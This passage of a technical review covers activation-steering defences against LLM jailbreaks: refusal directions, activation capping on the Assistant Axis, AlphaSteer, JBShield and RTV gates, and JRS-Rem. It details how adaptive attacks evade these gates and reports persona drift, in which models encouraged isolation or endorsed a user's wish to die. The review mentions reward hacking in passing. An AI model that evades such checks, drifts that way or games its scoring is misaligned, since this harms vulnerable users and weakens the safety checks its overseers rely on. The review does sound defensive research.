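Steering with the difference-in-means vector made the concept appear as strongly in the new languages as in English, but the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. A test that measured only the concept would have shown perfect transfer. Of the 13 methods that had a worthwhile effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the new languages.

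These concepts were mostly ordinary topics, and refusal may transfer differently. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the English refusal direction was closely aligned with the Belarusian one but almost perpendicular to the Bashkir one at the layer used for English. In Bashkir, the refusal signal peaked at layers 35–40 instead of layer 30. Work from 2025 reported roughly parallel refusal directions in every language it examined. A developer who tests a refusal vector only in widely spoken languages could therefore miss a complete failure in other languages.

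Changing a prompt within one language can also weaken steering. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a steering strength and kept it fixed while they added role prompts, changed the template, translated or encoded the text, or reduced the number of examples. Keeping the strength fixed resembles real use, since an operator can't retune a vector for each prompt. They tested four steering methods on six models and eight behaviours, including refusal. On a hallucination test, a difference-in-means vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 0.59 to 0.78. The steered score fell to 0.67 with a role prompt and to 0.72 with a changed template. The same role prompt lowered Gemma-7B's score by only 0.05 and raised Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.01, though steering had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B even without the role prompt.

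*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) reports a harsher result. The study used automated searches for small changes of wording that kept a prompt's meaning but made steering fail. Le and Le present this as a test of deployment conditions, in which users make typos and rephrase questions. But because they searched for failures instead of sampling ordinary typos, the results are closer to a worst case than to everyday use. The study covered four steering methods, six personality traits and five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

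The most informative measure is the share of reworded inputs on which steering still moves the model in the intended direction, compared with the unsteered model on the same text. For the difference-in-means vector on Qwen3-14B, rewording reduced this share from 90% to 41% for conscientiousness and from 81% to 33% for self-improvement. The largest drop, 64 percentage points, was for another method on the same model. In many other settings, especially on the largest model, the share was already close to 50%, or chance level, before any rewording.

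Other results in the study are weaker evidence. The steered model's confidence in the target answer fell to about 0.25 or less almost everywhere, but this uniformity is partly due to the search stopping once confidence dropped below a fixed low level. Le and Le also say that rewording weakened steering on nearly every input. On their largest model, however, it did so on only 50–70% of inputs for three of the traits, and random variation alone would produce about 50%.

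Le and Le also found that rewording the prompts used to build the vectors sometimes shifted the automatically chosen steering layer by more than ten layers. Vectors built from reworded prompts did recover some of the lost effect for two of the four methods, mainly on the larger models.

### One refusal direction or several?

Whether a refusal vector works on unfamiliar prompts depends partly on how models represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that models represent it as a single direction, because removing one vector stopped most refusals in 13 models. Two papers from 2025 dispute that claim.

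Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are perpendicular directions and no weight λ is negative. Vectors throughout the cone influence refusal, and every model tested had a cone of up to five dimensions, although the effect became less consistent as dimensions were added.

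A cone could still reflect a single mechanism, because perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction in early layers could change how strongly later layers expressed another. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, and again found several that controlled refusal. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once weakened refusal further. Changing only the prompt could also suppress one of them, so they are not merely a product of editing activations.

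In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and examined how this shifted its activations. One dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller perpendicular ones represented features such as role-play and hypothetical framing. Some of the smaller directions strengthened or weakened the dominant one. The main analysis covers one model and only what this fine-tuning changed, but it suggests that several signals feed into one main refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. This fits the finding by Zou and colleagues that a jailbroken Vicuna complied with requests it still represented as harmful.

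If refusal has a single direction, one vector built from a reasonable sample of harmful prompts should also work on new kinds of harm, and most failures should come from estimating the vector badly or applying it at the wrong strength. If refusal has several directions, the difference in means is a blend of them, in proportions that depend on which prompts the developer chose.

Suppose one kind of harmful request has activation (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and harmless requests have (0, 0). If three quarters of the harmful training prompts are of the first kind, the steering vector v is (0.75, 0.25). The projection onto v is 0.95 for the first kind and 0.32 for the second, and it averages 0.79 over the harmful training prompts. A gate with its threshold at 0.40, halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, would catch every request of the first kind and miss every request of the second.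 Adding v to the activations of all prompts could still work for both kinds if a push along either direction is enough to trigger refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 categories of refusal, which typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4–0.6. Yet on a test set of 200 prompts, adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30–50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond their abilities.

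One vector may therefore be enough to make a model refuse more often, even if it does not capture every reason for refusing. A better choice of vector can also limit over-refusal. On the XSTest benchmark, steering with the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimization led to more refusals of harmful requests than steering with the difference in means, at any given rate of over-refusal.

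## Does steering toward refusal or the assistant persona stop jailbreaks?

Many jailbreaks assign the model a character, such as a criminal or an amoral chatbot, who would answer a harmful question. A developer can respond by steering the model toward refusal or by keeping it in its usual role as a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues tested the second approach in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) and also found that models can slip out of the assistant role even without an attack.

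### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues worked with three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each. Every model then answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model picked out the answers that fully adopted the role, and the average activation over those answers became the role's vector. The same questions without a role gave the model's default activation. The Assistant Axis is the difference

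v = (average default activation) − (average of the role vectors).

A separate analysis of the role vectors found a similar direction. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first of these had a cosine similarity with v above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Bards and ghosts lay toward one end, and reviewers and consultants toward the other. The three models arranged the roles in nearly the same way (correlations above 0.92), so the axis seems to capture the main difference between the characters these models can play.

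### Deriving the capping rule

Let p = ⟨h, v⟩ be the projection of an activation h onto v, with v scaled to unit length. A high p means the model is close to its assistant persona. Activation capping raises p to τ if it is below that limit, and otherwise leaves h unchanged.

Adding c·v to h changes the projection to p + c, because ⟨v, v⟩ = 1, and changes nothing perpendicular to v. The rule therefore needs c = τ − p when p is below τ, and c = 0 otherwise. The expression −min(p − τ, 0) covers both cases, so

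h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so the minimum is −1 and the rule adds one unit of v, giving (2.6, 1.8), which has a projection of 3. The activation (3, 4) already has a projection of 5, so it doesn't change. Ordinary steering with a strength of 1 would have changed both.

This cap is a lower limit, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to models that game their scoring, but calls a lower limit a floor and an upper limit a cap.

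Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in a sample of 912,000 answers, some in the default persona and some in other roles. They applied the cap to every token, at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, because capping a single layer had little useful effect. This threshold was close to the average projection of default assistant answers, so capping probably makes small changes to many ordinary answers as well as large changes to unusual ones.

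### How well capping stopped persona jailbreaks

The main test used 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, sampled from an existing dataset that covers 44 categories of harm. Without protection, 65.3–88.5% of the pairs produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. Harmful questions without a persona prompt did so 0.5–4.5% of the time. A judge model scored the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

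Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama only. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. About 40% therefore remained, and

0.4 × 65.3% ≈ 26%, 0.4 × 88.5% ≈ 35%.

Roughly 290–390 of the 1,100 attacks would still have succeeded with capping. It prevented most of the harmful answers, but the models still gave them far more often than when asked the questions plainly, without a jailbreak.

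Scores barely changed on tests of instruction following (541 problems from IFEval), general knowledge (1,400 from MMLU-Pro), mathematics (1,000 from GSM8K) and emotional intelligence (171 from EQ-Bench), and some rose slightly. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal or legitimate role-play, such as writing dialogue for a villain, which a control that resists other personas seems most likely to harm. A related experiment is reassuring, though. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the assistant end of the axis without a cap, refusals rose only slightly, and the models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

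Lu and colleagues chose their settings using the same test that produced the 60% figure. They tried four limits and many ranges of layers, scored each combination on persona jailbreaks and the four benchmarks, and reported the best. They describe no separate set of jailbreaks for a final check, only a few case studies. Picking the best-scoring of many settings inflates the result, but probably not by much here. With 1,100 prompts and a true rate of 30%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.4 percentage points. The jailbreaks also didn't influence the direction of the axis, which came from ordinary role-play.

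A bigger limitation is that every prompt in the test worked by assigning a persona, the mechanism that capping targets. Lu and colleagues report no results for adaptive attacks or for jailbreaks that encode the request, add strings of odd characters, or build up over several messages.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, a later paper by other researchers, gives some support to the axis, though not to capping. The researchers combined one role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages and steered Qwen3-32B toward the assistant persona. The share of answers that gave clear harmful help fell from 51% to 23%, a 55% reduction. As before, the jailbreak was persona-based.

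The same paper shows why limits calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. The model's average default activation was above the limit in English but below it in all 30 other languages tested. Applying the limit would therefore alter normal answers in those languages, most of all in languages with little text on the web. The researchers did not run the model with the limit applied, so the effect on the quality or safety of its answers is unknown.

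### Persona drift in ordinary conversations

Lu and colleagues also tracked models' positions along the axis over long conversations without jailbreaks. Other AI models played the users in four settings: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each setting had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models mostly stayed near their assistant persona during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in the therapy and philosophy conversations. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift.

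The latest user message largely determined the next answer's position on the axis. A statistical model using only that message explained 53–77% of the variation in position. Practical questions and requests to edit text kept models in their usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away from it.

Lu and colleagues tested whether drifting from the assistant persona makes harmful answers more likely. They began conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the model answered harmfully (correlations of 0.39–0.52), so distance explains about 15–27% of the variation. The character also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more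 harmful answers.

In three case studies, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, Qwen supported a distressed user's withdrawal from other people, and Llama endorsed a user's wish to die. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the models gave more measured answers and suggested contact with other people. These hand-picked examples do not show how often capping prevents such failures. The user messages also stayed the same, so the replays do not show how users would have reacted to the new answers.

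The assistant persona may be less stable during coding than these simulations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models text from a real coding session of 1,242 user turns, then asked unrelated questions such as which programming language they liked best. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge rated how assistant-like each answer was from 0 to 3, and 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop was often present at the first measurement.

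This result concerns tone more than safety, since saying it likes Python doesn't make a model dangerous. *ContextEcho* also describes a simpler remedy than capping, which is to insert one short exchange that reminds the model of its role and demonstrates the expected style. This restored the usual tone in nearly all the models that received it.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

Steering toward refusal has a different weakness. Adding a refusal vector to every activation can block nearly all jailbreaks, but it also ruins the model for ordinary use. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

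h ← h + αΔh,

where Δ is a matrix and α sets the strength. They want Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. There is no explicit gate that switches steering on or off, because the matrix itself determines the size of the push.

The calculation has two steps. Put the activations of many harmless prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix H₀. Steering leaves all of them unchanged if

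ΔH₀ = 0,

which means that every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every harmless activation. The directions that meet this condition form the null space of H₀. To find them, Sheng and colleagues compute

H₀H₀ᵀ = UΛUᵀ,

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and Λ lists how strongly the harmless activations use each one. They collect the unused directions in a matrix Û and form P = ÛÛᵀ, which deletes from any activation everything except its components along those directions. Real activations use almost every direction at least a little, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest values in Λ as zero. Harmless activations therefore stay nearly, but not exactly, unchanged.

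In the second step they set Δ = MP and choose M so that harmful activations, the columns of H₁, receive the refusal vector. With R as a matrix whose columns are all copies of r, they minimize

‖MPH₁ − R‖² + β‖MP‖².

The first term measures how far the added vectors are from r, and the second discourages large entries that would overfit the training prompts. This is a standard regression problem with an exact solution,

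M = RH₁ᵀPᵀ(PH₁H₁ᵀPᵀ + βPPᵀ)⁺,

where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix. AlphaSteer therefore needs no fine-tuning of the language model.

The constraint protects harmless prompts that resemble the sample, but it doesn't guarantee the right response to new jailbreaks or unfamiliar harmless prompts. Suppose that activations have three numbers and that the third is always 0 in the harmless sample. P then keeps only the third number. If that number is 2 for every harmful training prompt, the solution (with β near zero) adds half the third number times r. At a strength of 1, the harmful training prompts receive the full refusal vector and the harmless sample receives nothing. But a new jailbreak whose third number is 0.2 receives only a tenth of r, so the model may still comply. An unfamiliar harmless prompt whose third number is 1 receives half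 of r, so the model may refuse it.

### AlphaSteer's results and later tests

Sheng and colleagues tested three models against seven published jailbreak methods, each applied to the same 100 harmful questions. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) and an ability score out of 100, which averages two mathematics tests, an instruction-following test and the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered.

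| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, fixed refusal vector | ASR, AlphaSteer | Ability, no defence | Ability, fixed refusal vector | Ability, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 0% | 8% | 67 | 29 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 0% | 3% | 78 | 20 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 1% | 2% | 64 | 2 | 62 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the fixed vector's protection and almost all of the model's ability. But on Llama, jailbreaks that hid the request in a cipher still succeeded 37% of the time, a large gap in protection that the averages do not show. The fixed refusal vector stopped all of these jailbreaks, so most likely the matrix produced too little of r for these prompts. The three models have only 7–9 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues say they do not know whether the method works on larger or reasoning models.

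The later tests found both failures from the three-number example. *Steering Beyond the Support* trained AlphaSteer for Mistral-7B on some families of jailbreak and tested it on others. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more harmful.

| Jailbreak families used in training | Unseen families, no defence | Unseen families, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
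| 1 | 59 | 32 |
| 2 | 55 | 29 |
| 3 | 56 | 30 |

AlphaSteer roughly halved the harm from unfamiliar jailbreaks. Adding a second and third family of jailbreaks to the training set hardly helped against the families still left out, while training on all six lowered the average score to 6. Much of AlphaSteer's strength therefore depends on training on similar attacks, and its more impressive figures are for attacks that a developer already knows about.

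AlphaSteer also caused more over-refusal than the original results suggested. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, it made models refuse only 1–3 percentage points more of the harmless XSTest questions. *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that on harder borderline questions from the OR-Bench benchmark, models refused 2–7% without a defence and 24–26% with AlphaSteer. *TERM* (2026) lists lower over-refusal rates for AlphaSteer, but they match the original XSTest results exactly and are probably not a new measurement.

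Two other groups also compared AlphaSteer with their own methods and reported better results with their own. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a worse trade-off between safety and ability for AlphaSteer on three models, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on prompts that the unprotected models had got wrong, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. AlphaSteer did best among the existing methods, but their own method scored about 11% higher on a combined measure of the two errors.

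Zhang and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer cannot escape the trade-off between preventing jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal. In the models they studied, the direction for judging a request harmless was almost perpendicular to the direction for answering it, so steering along the second affects harmless and harmful requests alike. This objection is strong against a fixed refusal vector but weaker against AlphaSteer, which uses the rest of the activation to decide how strongly to steer. AlphaSteer's over-refusal on OR-Bench is better evidence of a trade-off than the geometry. All three comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who had more reason to tune their own system than AlphaSteer. Still, all three indicate that AlphaSteer's original results overstate how well it handles new prompts.

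### What partial protection is worth

Most people who try a jailbreak probably copy an existing one, so a control that stops most known jailbreaks should prevent much casual misuse. But someone determined to get an answer can keep trying and needs only one attempt to succeed.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how repeated attempts affect a text filter's protection. On the chat model Vicuna, the filter cut one rewriting attack's success rate on a single try from 60% to 25%, a 58% reduction, similar to capping's 60%. When the attacker could try repeatedly, the filter cut the rate only from 91% to 60%. Capping's figure also describes single attempts, and capping may withstand repeated attempts better or worse than this filter.

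Attackers can choose their method as well as repeat it. The most effective method against the Llama model protected by AlphaSteer works 37% of the time, so the 8% average understates the risk from anyone who has compared a few methods. An attack designed for AlphaSteer might succeed more often, since the seven in the original test were general-purpose.

How much this weakens the case for steering depends on the harm. An attacker who obtains dangerous instructions once can save and share them, so blocking the previous ten attempts mostly just delays the harm. The evidence for either control is too weak to justify relying on it alone against harms of this kind. With persona drift, a distressed user is not trying to get past the cap, and each conversation that goes better is a benefit even if others still go badly. Capping looks better suited to this problem than to stopping determined attackers,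 but so far the only evidence that it prevents harmful drift is a few replayed conversations with simulated users.

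## Do controls that act only when they detect a harmful concept hold up?

AlphaSteer limits the damage to ordinary use by varying how strongly it steers the model. A gate is a simpler method that turns steering off when a prompt looks harmless. The developer can then steer strongly on the remaining prompts, but if the gate misses an attack, the model isn't steered.

### The arithmetic of gates

If the gate fires on a share g of the attacks that would succeed against the unprotected model, and steering stops a share s of the attacks it fires on, the control stops g × s overall. With g = 90% and s = 95%, it stops 85.5%. If the gate fires on only 40% of a new kind of attack and s is still 95%, the control stops 38%. Even a perfect steering vector would raise that only to 40%.

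False alarms matter too, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, including 1,000 attacks, and its gate fires on 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts. It fires on 900 attacks and about 50,000 harmless prompts, so 98% of its alarms are false. A looser threshold would catch more attacks but also make the model refuse more harmless prompts.

### Conditional activation steering

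The best-known gated method comes from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It uses a refusal vector to steer and a second vector, c, to decide when. To find c, they took 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and extracted the direction along which the activations varied most. The gate's score is the cosine similarity between an activation h and its own projection onto c. That projection is parallel to c, so (leaving aside a small non-linear adjustment) the score is

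|h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖),

which runs from 0 to 1. An automated search then chose the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets of prompts.

The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.031 on one model to 0.558 on another. On three of the seven models, harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones, so the gate there fires when the score is below the threshold. The score therefore happened to separate the training prompts without measuring how harmful they were, which gives little assurance that it will separate unfamiliar ones.

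Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Control | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19–81% | 0–5% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 77–100% | 46–99% |
| Refusal vector behind a gate | 70–91% | 2–7% |

The gate removed nearly all of the over-refusal and kept most of the gain in safety. These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often it fired. One model, Hermes 2 Pro, refused 19.3% of harmful prompts without steering, 98.0% with constant steering and 83.3% with the gate. If the prompts that the gate missed were otherwise typical, it fired on

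(83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3) ≈ 81%

of the harmful prompts. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for harmless ones. The gate thus missed nearly a fifth of the harmful requests, although nobody had disguised them and they came from the same categories as its training prompts.

The paper reports no tests on jailbreaks. Its harmless prompts were everyday instructions, not borderline questions. Its scoring counted any answer containing words such as "illegal" or "consequences" as a refusal, which probably inflated the refusal rates for harmful prompts. The gate checks only the prompt, so it cannot detect when an answer turns harmful later.

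A developer can also reverse the gate so that the model refuses everything except one permitted subject, such as health. The model then refuses unfamiliar requests by default, which suits a specialised assistant but not a general one. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this approach also worked on four kinds of harm that were absent from the training data, though it worked less well when the permitted subject resembled the others.

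### JBShield's two tests

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) designed JBShield, a gate specifically for jailbreaks. They argue that a jailbroken model still detects that a request is harmful, as Zou and colleagues' Vicuna experiment also suggested, but that the jailbreak activates a second concept that pushes the model to comply. JBShield therefore checks for both a "toxic" concept and a "jailbreak" concept.

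It computes two scores from the last token of the prompt, each at its own layer:

toxic score = cos(h − average harmless activation, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(h − average harmful activation, jailbreak direction)

JBShield scores each prompt on two directions in the model's activations. The toxic direction is the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the jailbreak direction is the main difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. Each score has a threshold that maximises the share of true cases caught minus the share of false alarms on a small calibration set. If both scores reach their thresholds, JBShield adds the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction. Requiring both scores reduces false alarms, but JBShield treats a prompt that falls short on either one as safe.

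Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models with 7–13 billion parameters, against nine published jailbreak methods. It classified prompts with an average accuracy of 95%. In a separate test with 50 prompts per method, it cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 2%. Protection was weaker on Mistral-7B, where the average attack success rate was still 10% and one method succeeded 36% of the time.

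These results assume the operator has seen the attack before, because JBShield needs 30 examples of each jailbreak method for calibration. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on one method and tested it on another, accuracy on Mistral-7B mostly stayed above 84% but fell to about 75% for one method, with many false alarms. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports accuracy of 83–87% for JBShield on three Qwen models.

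JBShield also flagged many harmless role-play prompts. Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 role-play jailbreaks with a harmless one. The gate correctly let 91–97% of these prompts through on three models, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. People who write elaborate fictional prompts could therefore trigger the control regularly.

### The re-evaluation of JBShield

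Zhang and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks, using 50 prompts per model for each. They reported a 0% attack success rate for all three on Llama-3-8B, but one attack reached 14% on Mistral-7B and another reached 18% on Vicuna-7B. Their text gives an average of 0.4% for the attack that reached 18%, but the figures in their table average 3.6%.

In May 2026, Derya and Sunar retested JBShield on Llama-3-8B. They had full access to the model and knew JBShield's directions and thresholds. The five versions of their attack had an average success rate of 46.2%.

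That figure is the share of candidate prompts that succeeded, and the search did not produce a candidate for every request. In the strongest version, 53.4% of 88 candidates succeeded, or 47 of the original 100 harmful requests. Across all five versions, the attack succeeded on an average of about 43 requests in 100.

These successes are prompts that passed the gate and got a harmful answer from the unsteered model. Derya and Sunar also ran the attacks with JBShield's steering, whose two parts can trigger separately even when the combined gate does not fire. The ASR fell to 23.5–30.7% of candidates, or 27 of 100 requests in the strongest version. This is the fairer measure because it tests the whole control.

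Poor calibration does not explain the failure. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples and repeated the attack, the ASR against the gate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% and did not fall steadily as the number of examples grew. But they tested only one model, with white-box access, so JBShield might stop a larger share of black-box attacks.

### Checking consistency across layers

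Derya and Sunar propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which blocks suspicious prompts instead of steering the model. For each of the last five tokens, it measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three of the model's 32 layers. These 15 numbers form a profile of the prompt.

RTV compares this profile with those of ordinary harmless prompts and plain harmful ones, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

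d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here f is the prompt's profile, μ is the average profile of a group, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how they move together. Suppose there are only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). A prompt at (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt at (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5 because the combination is unusual, even though each number is as ordinary as in the first prompt.

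RTV measures the prompt's distance to each of the two groups and blocks the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that RTV wrongly blocks about 5% of ordinary prompts. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. It counts plain harmful requests as ordinary, so it relies on the model to refuse them.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 prompts from attacks on JBShield, and it caught all of them. They also tested it on nine standard jailbreak methods, with 50 prompts per method. RTV caught every prompt from five of the methods, but only 72% from one and 58% from another, which uses a second language model to rewrite requests into natural prose. JBShield's accuracy on that method was also low, at 77%.

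In the adaptive test, Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of its layers, statistics and threshold. Their better attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took about 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. Most attempts ran out of their allotted computation, but the successful ones usually finished early, which suggests that more computation alone would not help much.

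The 7% is probably not the worst case. Although the natural-prose method wasn't designed to evade RTV, 42% of its prompts get past it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, that method succeeded 30% of the time against an undefended Llama-3-8B. If the prompts RTV misses are as effective as the rest, about 13% of the method's prompts would succeed (0.42 × 30%). Derya and Sunar's adaptive attacks used a different approach, so an adaptive attack in natural prose is an obvious next test.

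The evidence that RTV works because it checks consistency across layers is also mixed. A single-layer version caught 97.6% of the 164 prompts, so the other two layers added only the last few. They may help more against an attacker who knows about RTV, but the adaptive test did not include the single-layer version.

### JRS-Rem

In models that accept images, adding a picture can weaken refusal even when the harmful request is in plain text. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that a blank image raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28 percentage points. Their control, JRS-Rem, measures how the image shifts the model's internal representations and removes the jailbreak-related part of that shift.

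It first processes the prompt with and without the image and subtracts one activation from the other to get the shift Δh. The direction d, scaled to length one, runs from the average activation of 50 harmful prompts that the model refused to that of 50 harmful prompts that it answered. The part of the shift along d is s = Δh · d. The gate fires if s / ‖Δh‖ is above 0.2, and the control then applies

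h ← h − s·d.

For example, let d = (1, 0) and Δh = (3, 4), which has length 5. Then s = 3 and the ratio is 3/5 = 0.6, so the gate fires. The control removes the component along d (3) and keeps the other component (4), which may represent what the picture shows. Harmless prompts typically had ratios below 0.1 and successful jailbreaks above 0.3.

On one set of harmful requests with images, JRS-Rem cut the ASR from 85% to 12% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 72% to 2% on another model. It was less effective when the text was innocuous and only the image conveyed the harm, cutting the ASR on LLaVA from 67% to 35%. Scores on three tests of ordinary ability barely changed, but none of these tests measures refusals of borderline questions. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered only 2.4% of the first set without any defence, so JRS-Rem could make little difference there. JRS-Rem does not address text-only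 jailbreaks.

Wei and colleagues also ran a white-box adaptive test on 100 examples with LLaVA-1.5-7B. An attack that ignored JRS-Rem succeeded 79% of the time without it and 12% with it. Three versions designed with full knowledge of JRS-Rem succeeded 14%, 6% and 12% of the time, so that knowledge raised the success rate by at most two percentage points.

### Why the results differ

The table collects the adaptive tests of the three controls.

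| Control | Testers | Model | Test size | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Its developers | Llama-3-8B | 50 prompts per attack | 0% |
| JBShield, gate only | Derya and Sunar | Llama-3-8B | 100 requests | 47 of 100 requests |
| JBShield with steering | Derya and Sunar | Llama-3-8B | 100 requests | 27 of 100 requests |
| RTV | Its developers | Llama-3-8B | 100 requests | 7% |
| JRS-Rem | Its developers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100 examples | 14% |

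Differences in design may explain part of the gap. JBShield's gate depends on two scores, and an attacker has to defeat only one. RTV combines 15 measurements into a single score, and Derya and Sunar argue that a prompt that weakens refusal will usually produce abnormal values on some of them. JRS-Rem's reference point is the model's activation for the text alone, which the image cannot alter. JRS-Rem also tests for the same shift that it removes, so an image that stays below the threshold should be less able to push the model towards compliance.

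The other explanation is that the low figures for RTV and JRS-Rem come from their developers' own tests. JBShield's developers reported a figure lower than either on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar write that the JBShield paper does not describe its adaptive attack in detail and that no code for the attack was available, so outsiders could not check whether it was serious.

The attack in Wei and colleagues' test seems weak. An attacker who knows about a defence can always use the attack that ignores it, which succeeded 12% of the time, so the version that took the defence into account should have done at least as well. It succeeded only 6% of the time. It also used one alteration for all 100 examples, which is probably harder than fitting one to each. Derya and Sunar note that attackers with more direct access to a model's numerical inputs have beaten detectors related to RTV, but they did not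 test RTV against such attackers.

Developers know their own control better than anyone, so they can still learn a lot by attacking it, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. Derya and Sunar had reasons both to break JBShield and to find RTV secure. Their result on JBShield is the more trustworthy of the two because harmful answers are direct evidence of a weakness, whoever obtains them. A failed attack shows only that one team did not succeed with the methods and effort it chose, so the 7% and 14% are better read as minimum estimates of what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

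## Are sparse autoencoder features a more reliable basis for control?

The gates and steering vectors covered so far come from comparing sets of prompts, so they can also reflect unintended differences between the sets. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might avoid this problem because it learns features without labels, and many of those features seem to represent a single recognisable concept. A developer who finds the feature for refusal could, in principle, strengthen it without changing anything else.

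### How an SAE finds features

Researchers train an SAE on the activations from one layer of a language model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h, called ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each number in z is the value of one feature. The function σ sets most of these values to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise

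‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature values, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that sum. Some SAEs use no penalty and keep only the k largest values.

The penalty determines which features the SAE learns. For example, an SAE trained on activations with two numbers might have features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second because its penalty is lower. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), that direction gets its own feature, even though the other two features could already describe every activation.

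There are two reasons to expect SAE features to allow more precise control. First, an SAE has more features than the activation has dimensions, which leaves room for a separate direction for each concept, whereas a difference in means probably mixes the intended concept with traces of others. Second, researchers can label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

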